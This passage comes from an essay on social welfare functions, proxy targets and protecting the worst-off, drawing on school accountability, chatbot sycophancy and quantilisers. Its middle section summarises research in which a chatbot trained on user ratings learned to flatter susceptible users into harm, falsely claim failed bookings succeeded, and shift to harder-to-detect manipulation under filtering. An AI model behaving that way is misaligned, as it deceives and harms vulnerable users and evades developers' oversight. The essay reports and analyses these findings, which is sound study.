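Maximising the average can even mean adding a life that is not worth living rather than adding good ones. If ten people have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 7 lowers it to 8.5. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

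Maximin has similar problems when the population can vary. It also ranks one person at 11 above a million at 10. Adding the million people at −99 leaves the minimum at −100, so maximin counts their creation as neither better nor worse. If the first person's welfare also rose to −99, maximin would count the whole change as an improvement. Maximin does better in Arrhenius's kind of case, because it ranks adding ten people at 7 above adding one at −1. But if everyone is at 10, it ranks creating a million people at 100 and one at 9 below creating no one, although all of them would have good lives.

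Counting everyone who ever lives causes another difficulty. Whether having a child raises the average then depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit thought could not be relevant. And because the worst life in history is probably already over, nothing anyone does now could raise the minimum.

### Keeping the list fixed

One reply is to compare outcomes only for a fixed list of people. A commenter on Goetz's post suggests maximising average utility across all living people, then adds that the dead should count too. If the council draws up its list before it acts and keeps anyone who dies on it with a welfare of 0, killing the person at 1 no longer looks like an improvement, because the average falls from 9.1 to 9 and the minimum from 1 to 0.

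The same approach works for people who move away or stop using a service, if someone keeps track of them. In the example with error rates of 20 and 50 per cent, the average over everyone who signs up is 35 per cent, no matter how many leave.

A fixed list of people is less useful when a policy affects people who don't exist yet. Goetz asks whether average utilitarians should stop people from having children who would be worse off than average. A council that counts only existing people avoids that conclusion, but it would have no objection to creating someone who would live in unrelieved agony, as long as nobody else suffered. Most large policies also affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, the populations under two different policies may have hardly anyone in common, so the list would leave out almost everyone the policies affect.

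### A critical level

A different reply gives each possible life a value of its own. The critical level, c, is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The score of a population is then

(u₁ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

This is equivalent to adding imaginary people with welfare c to the smaller of two populations until both are the same size, then comparing their average welfare.

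With c = 0, the score is total welfare. The nine people score 90 without the person at 1 and 91 with that person, so it is better that the tenth person exists. But for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living scores higher. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, and more than 10 trillion people at 0.1 have a higher total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

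A higher critical level avoids that result but leads to others. With c = 5, the ten people score 41 and the nine without the person at 1 score 45, so it would have been better if that person had never existed, even though their life is worth living. Adding 27 people at 1 lowers the score by 108, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by 105, so by this measure it is better to add the tortured life.

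A council that prefers the minimum can use imaginary people too. With c = 0, it adds an imaginary person at 0 to the nine people at 10, which lowers their minimum from 10 to 0. The population that includes the person at 1 then has the higher minimum, so the council no longer has a reason to remove anyone whose life is worth living. But if all existing lives are worth living, the council would refuse to create a group of new people, however many of them had excellent lives, if one of them would be at −0.01.

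## Evidence from school targets and from AI trained on user feedback

A school can improve its results without expelling its weakest pupils by giving any extra teaching to others. American schools had a reason to do this under the No Child Left Behind Act, which from 2002 held them responsible for the share of pupils who reached a set standard in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996.

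*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago pupils who took the tests after each reform with similar pupils who took them before. Both reforms noticeably raised the scores of pupils in the middle of the range, but not of those at the bottom.

To see why a pass rate can have this effect, suppose a teacher has 18 spare hours for five pupils, each hour raises one pupil's score by one point, and the pass mark is 50.

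| Use of the 18 hours | Scores | Pass rate | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 38, 44, 55, 80 | 40% | 47.4 | 20 |
| Highest pass rate | 20, 50, 50, 55, 80 | 80% | 51.0 | 20 |
| Highest minimum | 38, 38, 44, 55, 80 | 40% | 51.0 | 38 |

The pupil at 44 needs 6 hours to pass and the pupil at 38 needs 12, which together use all 18 of the teacher's hours. The pupil at 20 needs 30 hours, more than the teacher has, so time spent on her would not raise the pass rate, and nor would time spent on the two pupils who have already passed. The average rises by 3.6 points however the teacher divides the hours, so a school that wanted the highest average would have no reason to neglect the pupil at 20.

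The best rival explanation for the Chicago results is that the weakest pupils may gain least from extra teaching, and so would have fallen behind under any target that counted everyone's points equally. But the standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whatever standard applied. Slow learning alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Their evidence on attention is indirect, since it comes from test scores.

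Results for the weakest pupils differ across other studies of school targets. Randall Reback found in 2008 that Texas pupils did better than expected when their own results mattered more to their school's rating, which fits the Chicago findings. But low-scoring pupils also did better in mathematics when many of their classmates' results mattered, so some of the extra effort seems to have reached them. In 2011 Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already held schools accountable with states that began to do so only because of the Act. They found that the Act raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores, including those of pupils near the bottom, but found no gain in reading.

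These findings can all be right. If the pass mark in the small class were 35, only the pupil at 20 would be failing, and the teacher would spend 15 of the 18 hours on her. An easy standard can therefore help the weakest pupils, while a hard one gives schools a reason to neglect them. The results also depend on the choice of test, and Dee and Jacob used a national test that had no consequences for schools. Teachers can coach pupils near the pass mark in the kinds of question that come up on the official test, and the resulting gains may not appear on another test of the same subject.

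### Chatbots that learn whom to encourage

A test score is usually related to what a pupil has learned, but a chatbot's ratings can rise because it has given someone bad advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to maximise its users' ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until its ratings stopped rising.

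In one of the four settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers taking medicines from work to sell, and the chatbot calls her plan clever.

The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Each user's short personal description presented them as either susceptible (gullible or too dependent on the chatbot) or independent. Independent users rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving well with the rest.

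An example with invented ratings shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose independent users rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate sound advice 5 and harmful encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.94 | 5 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 | 2 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8.02 | 8 |

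If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would raise its average rating only if more than 60 per cent of users were susceptible, so the majority's ratings would protect a susceptible minority. Once the chatbot can tell users apart, encouraging the susceptible ones raises its average rating however few they are. If sound advice is really worth 8 to every user and encouragement is worth 1, encouraging only the susceptible users lowers average welfare from 8 to 7.86 and minimum welfare from 8 to 1.

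Maximising the lowest rating would not help. Under the harmful policy, the lowest rating rises from 5 to 8 because the people the chatbot harms are pleased with it. Training for the worst-served group would fail for the same reason if it relied on these ratings.

The chatbot learned to identify susceptible users even without being told that they were gullible. When the two groups differed only in favourite colour, it learned that users who liked red, rather than blue, were susceptible. In another variation, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could learn a user's type only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

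However, half of the users in these variations were susceptible, which makes the chatbot's task much easier. With the invented ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating once the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 60 per cent. If half of all users are susceptible, a clue is strong enough when it is more than 1.5 times as common among susceptible users as among others. If 2 per cent are susceptible, it must be about 74 times as common. The personal descriptions were nearly perfect clues. Real clues are likely to be weaker, although a chatbot with months of conversation in its memory may have many of them.

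No real users took part, and the researchers chose the 2 per cent figure rather than estimating how many people are susceptible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other settings were unrealistic. For example, a booking tool always failed. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small minority, but not how often this happens in practice. Similar harm emerged when the researchers trained several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to one model. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

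Standard tests did not detect the problem. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible did no worse than the original model on published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reader would seldom have found an admission of bad intent.

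Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it could also backfire. In the booking setting, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, partly on user ratings. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

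OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's own tests of the model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

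An A/B test would probably have missed a severe harm to a few people even if those people had reported it accurately. If an update makes 0.15 per cent of users worse off by 5 points on a 10-point scale, the average falls by 0.0075 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the test needs about 570,000 users in each group for that fall to be twice its standard error. If everyone else gains 0.01 points, the average rises instead.

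The episode is good evidence that user ratings can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about the worst-off users. OpenAI's account has no figures on which users the update harmed or how badly. The model may have flattered everyone a little rather than mainly flattering a susceptible few. The new ratings may also be only part of the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

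OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Personalisation is the obvious answer, but it also allowed Williams and colleagues' chatbot to exploit a minority of users. OpenAI's other remedies were to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when A/B tests look good.

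### Rare harms among very large numbers of users

A developer can also look for severe problems without waiting for them to affect an average. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of severe distress in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The last two columns below give the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult test conversations, before and after it updated GPT-5.

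| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Even the largest of these improvements, from 27 to 92 per cent good answers for 0.07 per cent of users, would raise the share of good answers across all users by less than 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI says it now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard safety tests.

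The estimates are rough because even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones when a condition is very rare. If one person in 10,000 is ill and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, there will be about ten false alarms for each person who is ill. Experts also don't always agree on what a good answer is, and the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

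The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot in a crisis. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how hard it is to establish a causal link, although there are anecdotal reports of delusions in people with no earlier condition. A chatbot can still make matters worse for people who were already unwell, so the quality of its answers to them matters.

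In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

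About 8 per cent of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software made up about 40 per cent of all use. If programmers start using Claude more, the overall rate will fall even if nothing improves for people who ask about their relationships.

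The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than usual, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. The higher ratings in the first two groups support the central assumption in Williams and colleagues' simulation, that some people reward a chatbot for misleading them.

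This evidence is not conclusive, because people choose whether to leave a rating and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Training signals can also be less harmful than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not much change the rate of problematic ones.

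Their rates are uncertain too. The classifier was within one level of a human rater's judgement more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale that is a loose standard for counting rare, severe cases. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, but it found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

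Averages can be just as uninformative about chatbot use. OpenAI reported that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours in a row (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 2 per cent used it for three hours every day, they would contribute only 3.6 minutes to the average. The average would still be 15 minutes if everyone else used it for about 11.6 minutes a day.

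### Testing for the rare cases

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, collected through a survey and a support organisation. One of the conversations ends with the user's suicide. The study left out logs without signs of delusion, so it can show what such cases look like but not how common they are. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test for chatbot behaviours associated with delusions, argues for using realistic material of this kind, including long conversations with vulnerable people, because ordinary collections of chats contain too little of it.

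Outsiders can also test a system by posing as vulnerable users. In October 2026 the non-profit organisation Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which can alert parents when a conversation suggests danger. The testers created more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The Korea Times reports that alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have been over by then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Such a test can find a fault, but it uses too few accounts to estimate how many teenagers the fault affects.

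A developer that looked only at the most severe cases could make its chatbot worse for everyone else without noticing. Most earlier mental health tests focused on emergencies and gave little information about other conversations, so the test presented in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop it.

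### Threshold, omission or averaging

These cases need different remedies because the proxies failed in different ways. In Chicago, the target failed because it used a threshold. The schools already had the lowest scorers' results, so the authorities could have corrected the target without collecting new data, for example by rewarding gains at every level.

The GPT-4o update is mainly a case of omission. No release test measured sycophancy, so the model could become more sycophantic without lowering its test scores. The theorem about omitted features predicts the result of continued optimisation, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

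In Williams and colleagues' simulation, as in the airline schedules, an overall average hides what happens to a minority. The airline that gained nothing was easy to find in the figures, but the susceptible users gave high ratings, so even a separate average for them would have looked excellent. Somebody other than the user has to judge the conversation to discover the harm, as the clinicians did for OpenAI.

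## Objectives that protect the worst-off and still count everyone

A council with perfect information still has to choose an objective. If it maximises average welfare, one person can be left with nothing. Maximising the minimum instead can take almost everything from everyone else. Several objectives lie between these two, and they differ in how much welfare they guarantee the worst-off person and how much they reduce average welfare to do so.

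### A fixed inequality aversion

The simplest compromise is to fix α at a value between the extremes. At α = 2, the social welfare function is −(1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ). Suppose a policy would lower one person's welfare from 10 to 1 and raise many other people's from 100 to 101.

Loss to the one person: 1/1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Gain to each of the others: 1/100 − 1/101 = 1/10,100

Number of gains that equal the loss: 0.9 × 10,100 = 9,090

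If more than 9,090 people gain, the function ranks the policy as an improvement. A higher α raises this number but never removes it.

| Inequality aversion (α) | Number of people whose one-point gains equal the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 9,090 |
| 3 | 502,000 |
| 4 | 34 million |
| 5 | 2.6 billion |
| 6 | 206 billion |

At α = 6, one-point gains to people at 100 would outweigh the loss only if the number of people gaining were far larger than the world's population. But a council with α = 6 would lower about 4,850 people from 100 to 10 in order to raise one person from 1 to 1.01.

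Bertsimas and colleagues suggest using worst-case losses to find values of α that balance these two dangers. They would fix α once, as a long-term policy, because parties with competing interests are unlikely to accept a value that changes from case to case. For four parties, as in their airline study, 0.5 to 2 is a sensible range to consider. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 increases the highest possible price of fairness from about 18 to 30 per cent but lowers the highest possible price of efficiency from 83 to 32 per cent. The same values protect the worst-off much less in a large population. To keep the guaranteed share of the best achievable minimum roughly constant, α has to grow with the logarithm of the number of people.

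A little inequality aversion sometimes hardly lowers average welfare. *When to Ask a Question* models an AI assistant that must guess a user's preferences or ask about them. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences, and each question is as bad for a user as one wrong guess. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no preferences, 80 per cent of users belong to the larger group, and each of a user's preferences has a 10 per cent chance of differing from the one typical of their group.

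| Number of questions | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| One | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An assistant that maximises the average asks nothing and treats everyone as a member of the larger group. An assistant with even slight inequality aversion asks one question, which lowers the average by 0.02 and raises the smaller group's expected utility by more than 6.

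### Two tyrannies

The two dangers at α = 6 and below are the subject of a well-known result. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, ask whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Anyone who answers no seems to want the following conditions:

- *Non-aggregation*: if a poor, worst-off person gains enough, this justifies a small loss to each of the best-off, however many of them there are.
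- *Aggregation*: for at least some size of population, large enough gains to everyone else justify a small enough loss to one person.
- *Replication invariance*: copying every person in both outcomes the same number of times doesn't change which outcome is better.
- *Weak Pareto*: an outcome in which everybody is better off is better.
- *Pigou–Dalton transfer*: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make the outcome worse, provided that nothing is lost and they don't swap places.

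No consistent ranking meets all five. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) gives a short proof, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that a gain of 5 to a worst-off person below 20 justifies a loss of 1 to everyone above 90. Suppose also that, with two people, welfare levels of 9 and 110 are at least as good as 10 and 100.

1. Make 100 copies of each person. By replication invariance, 100 people at 9 and 100 at 110 are at least as good as 100 at 10 and 100 at 100.
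2. Starting from the people at 9 and 110, raise one poor person by 5 and lower every rich person by 1. By non-aggregation, this is no worse.
3. Share the poor person's gain equally among all 100 poor people, so that each gains 0.05. By Pigou–Dalton, this is no worse either.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rich have lost 1 eleven times.

The poor are now at 9.55 and the rich at 99. The chain of steps implies that this is at least as good as having the poor at 10 and the rich at 100. But everybody is worse off, so weak Pareto implies that it is worse.

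At least one of the conditions has to be given up. A council with a fixed α gives up non-aggregation, as the example of the 9,090 people shows, and a council that follows maximin gives up aggregation. The conditions could be weakened, for example by giving priority only to people who are poor in absolute terms over people who are affluent, but *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, shows that the conflict remains even when they are weakened considerably. The ranking could also be allowed to be inconsistent, but the paper's result requires very little consistency, only that there are no cycles in which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A.

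One can also give up replication invariance. The "geometric Gini" rule gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, then 4, 8 and so on, so the worst-off person always has more weight than everyone else together. A change that benefits her is therefore an improvement if no one else loses more than she gains. Large gains to others can still outweigh a small loss to her.

In the village, the rule ranks the port above no change, by 115 to 104. If a province must decide whether two identical villages should both build a port, the two worst-off people have weights of 512 and 256, and the rule ranks no change above the ports. Most people would find it odd for the right choice to depend on whether an identical village exists elsewhere. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard replication invariance as highly plausible and would rather question the other conditions.

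In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber defend a more general rule of this type, in which weights can fall more slowly from one rank to the next. Sakamoto objects that the weights still become negligible in a large population. Suppose each person's weight is 1.01 times that of the next better-off person, and the rule adds up the weighted square roots of welfare. In a population of a million people at 100, the rule then counts it as worse to lower one person to 90 in order to raise 999,000 others to 300. So even a 1 per cent difference between neighbouring weights can lead to the tyranny of non-aggregation.

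Sakamoto also shows that giving up replication invariance isn't enough to reconcile non-aggregation with the requirement that a fixed number of large gains can always outweigh one small loss. Non-aggregation is compatible with requiring instead that large gains to a sufficient *share* of the population can outweigh the loss.

### Welfare below zero and the Prosperity Gap

A fixed α has a more practical limitation. The power functions need welfare to be positive, which is why *Optimal Voting* assumes positive utilities throughout. They can't score a life of unrelieved agony. An exponential function, which economists call the Kolm–Pollak form, can:

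W(u) = −(1/k) × log[(e^(−ku₁) + … + e^(−kuₙ))/n]

Here k is a positive number with the same role as α. When k is close to 0, the score is close to the average, and as k grows, the score approaches the minimum. Adding 10 to everybody's welfare adds 10 to the score of every outcome, so the ranking no longer depends on where zero is. It still depends on the unit, so converting a 0 to 10 scale to a 0 to 100 scale requires dividing k by 10 to keep the same ranking.

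The dilemma also applies to the exponential form. At k = 0.1, one-point gains to about 124,000 people with welfare of 100 offset one person's fall from 10 to 1.

The World Bank already uses the equivalent of α = 2 for incomes. Its Prosperity Gap, described in the Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction*, is the average factor by which people would have to multiply their incomes to reach $28 a day. The factor is 2 for someone on $14 a day and 4 for someone on $7. Each person's factor is 28 divided by their income, so a lower average factor means a higher score at α = 2. An equal percentage rise in income counts twice as much for the person on $7 as for the person on $14, and an extra dollar counts four times as much. If welfare is the logarithm of income, the Prosperity Gap also gives the same ranking as the exponential form with k = 1.

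The global gap fell from close to 13 in 1981 to 4.5 in 2026. This improvement is as large as if everyone's income had risen from a little over $2 a day to a little over $6. The World Bank prefers this measure to the income growth of the poorest 40 per cent, which gives more weight to the richer members of that group. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues proposed the index in *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* because governments and researchers rarely use existing measures of this kind, which are often hard to explain.

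The Prosperity Gap is very sensitive to the lowest recorded incomes. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person with a recorded income of 1 cent a day would add 2.8 to the average. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) notes that surveys measure income in rich countries but consumption in most poorer ones. Everyone has to consume something, but a retired person living on savings can have an income of zero, which would make the gap infinite. Users of the measure therefore need a rule for handling the lowest figures, and the result may depend on that rule.

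### A guaranteed floor

A council can also guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare and maximise the average subject to that guarantee. Rawls discussed a version of this called "restricted utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it protects basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees a social minimum, and then maximises average utility. The minimum might be a third of the median income, or whatever meets the basic needs of a decent life.

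The worst-off person's guarantee is then simply the floor, and its cost is often easy to calculate. Take the ten people who share 100 units of a resource, nine of whom gain 1 from each unit while the tenth gains only 0.01. A floor of f requires 100f units for the tenth person, so

average = 10 − 9.9f

A floor of 0.1 lowers average welfare from 10 to 9.01, and a floor of 0.5 lowers it to 5.05. Each additional point on the floor lowers the average by 9.9 points. The council can see this in advance and decide whether the reduction is too large.

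A floor gives no protection above its own level. In the village, a council with a floor of 1 would build the port and let the worst-off villager fall from 2 to 1. One of Rawls's main objections was that once the floor is met, the better-off may gain at the expense of the worst-off. He feared that the worst-off would then become a discouraged underclass that no longer takes part in public life. He also expected endless disputes over where to set the floor. Still, he conceded that restricted utility is much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism, because the maximin argument from behind the veil of ignorance loses its force once the worst position is acceptable.

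The other difficulty is that a floor may be impossible to meet. Among the ten people, no floor above about 0.92 can be met, so a council told to maximise the average subject to a floor of 1 has no outcome to choose. If it instead gets as close to the floor as it can, it is applying maximin, and the average falls to 0.92.

Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, describe a rule that can compare any two distributions of welfare. It adds up everyone's welfare but ignores any welfare a person has above a cutoff, and it uses the ordinary total only to break ties. With a cutoff of 10, it ranks (1, 10, 10) above (2, 9, 9), because the totals are 21 and 20. Maximin ranks them the other way round.

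However, a higher cutoff can be much worse for a person who is hard to help. With a cutoff of 1, the rule gives each of the nine 1 unit and the tenth person the other 91, which raises her welfare to 0.91. With a cutoff of 12, the nine could use 108 units before they all reached it. Until they reach it, a unit does more good for any of them than for the tenth person, so they get all 100 units and she gets nothing.

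Sakamoto proposes a softer floor, which is also his answer to the dilemma of the two tyrannies:

score = (1 − λ) × average welfare − λ × total shortfall below the threshold

λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the threshold is 10. If one person falls from 10 to 1, the score drops by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points, apart from a tiny effect on the average in a large population. If everybody else gains one point, that adds at most 0.8 to the score, no matter how many people there are. If everybody else gains three points, that adds about 2.4, and the policy counts as an improvement. The rule therefore prevents small gains to the 9,090 people, or to any larger number, from outweighing the loss, without giving the worst-off absolute priority.

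This works because the rule adds up shortfalls but averages welfare, which also makes it violate replication invariance. When many people are below the threshold, they get almost absolute priority. In a country of 100 million, a loss of 0.01 to each of a million poor people would outweigh a gain of 2,000 points to everybody else. When only one person suffers, the rule may offer too little protection. Sakamoto acknowledges that, with λ at 0.2 and a threshold of 0, doubling everyone else's welfare from 100 to 200 would justify lowering one person from 0 to −100.

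### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Floors are popular with people who don't know what their own position will be. From the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own share, and then paid them according to it. The groups could choose to maximise the average income, to maximise the lowest income, or to maximise the average while either limiting inequality or guaranteeing a floor. Of about 80 groups, more than three quarters chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

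Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), with about 2,500 participants in five studies. Participants played a game in which group members harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. An AI assistant could either concentrate on the dense fields, which produced the largest total harvest, or help the players who were worst off. People who didn't yet know which field they would have were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off. They were also more likely to cite fairness and to stand by their choice once they knew their field.

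Both sets of results fit a preference for giving the worst-off substantial but limited priority. The students rejected maximising the minimum, while the later participants favoured the worst-off. But Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a floor, so participants who wanted a compromise had to choose one side. The students also risked little, and someone who risks a few dollars may accept a lower floor than someone who risks a lifetime of poverty.

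### A smooth minimum

In a comment on *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that Goodhart effects would be much weaker if a proxy used "smooth-mins" of the variables people care about. A smooth minimum mostly follows the lowest variable but gives some weight to the rest. The variables could be different goods, such as health and friendship, or the welfare of different people. When they are the welfare of different people, the usual smooth minimum ranks outcomes the same way as the exponential form.

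Neth's example of two people who share an income of 20 shows why this helps. Each person's welfare is the base-2 logarithm of their income, and a mistaken proxy gives the first person too much weight. The table shows the second person's final welfare when the council maximises a weighted sum and when it maximises a smooth minimum with the same mistaken weight on the first term.

| Mistaken weight on the first person | Weighted sum | Smooth minimum, k = 1 | Smooth minimum, k = 5 |
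|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mistake) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 3.20 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 3.04 |
| Second person omitted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the second person falls behind, the weight on her welfare grows and soon makes up for the mistake. This can't happen if the proxy omits her. Armstrong likewise says in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the Goodhart problem will always remain if some of the key variables are missing.

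Maximising the smooth minimum also guarantees an outcome whose true minimum is within (log n)/k of the best achievable, because the score, without the division by n, lies at most (log n)/k below the true minimum. With 8 billion people and k = 5, that is about 4.6 points, which is a strong guarantee on a scale of 0 to 100. It weakens far more slowly as the population grows than the guarantee from a fixed α.

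Like maximin, it can greatly reduce average welfare. The following table compares three of these objectives for the ten people, before and after the tenth person becomes ten times harder to help.

| Objective | Minimum and average if she gains 0.01 per unit | Minimum and average if she gains 0.001 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 0.53 and 4.79 | 0.08 and 2.22 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.50 and 5.05 | Impossible |
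| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | 0.54 and 4.68 | 0.04 and 6.25 |

In the middle column, a council could reach almost the same outcome with any of the three objectives, but they lead to different outcomes when circumstances change. As the tenth person becomes harder to help, a council using a fixed α raises its spending on her from 53 to 78 units, while one using the smooth minimum cuts it from 54 to 37. A council that tests its objective only on familiar cases may not discover which of these responses it has chosen.

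Armstrong himself later argued against maximising a minimum in a related setting, where an AI system is uncertain which of many variables matter. Suppose the system is certain that people need just one of a trillion trillion variables kept positive, but uncertain which one. A system that maximises the worst case must treat all of them as necessary. If one is already negative, the system will sacrifice almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of repairing it. Armstrong would rather estimate how likely each variable is to matter and average over the possibilities. He argues that anyone with a good reason to think a minimum is safer can use that reason to improve the average.

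A commenter replied with the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. Planning for the worst case is sensible if an opponent who knows how drivers choose their routes has placed the mines. When the council knows people's welfare, neither argument helps much, because the worst-off person certainly matters and can be badly off without any opponent.

### Searching less hard

The last design keeps the council's objective but limits how hard the council optimises it. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantiliser". It starts with ordinary actions, such as the plans officials would normally propose, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often each action ordinarily occurs.

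This multiplies the chance of any action by at most 1/q. If the ordinary actions cause a certain amount of harm on average, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

The guarantee covers every kind of harm, including harm nobody has measured. It would therefore protect the villager without a telephone even when the data omit her, which a fixed α, a floor and a smooth minimum all fail to do.

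Suppose officials would normally choose at random among 1,000 plans, whose effects on measured average welfare follow a bell curve. The plan with the highest measured average would lower the welfare of the villager without a telephone from 2 to 0, and the other 999 plans would not affect her.

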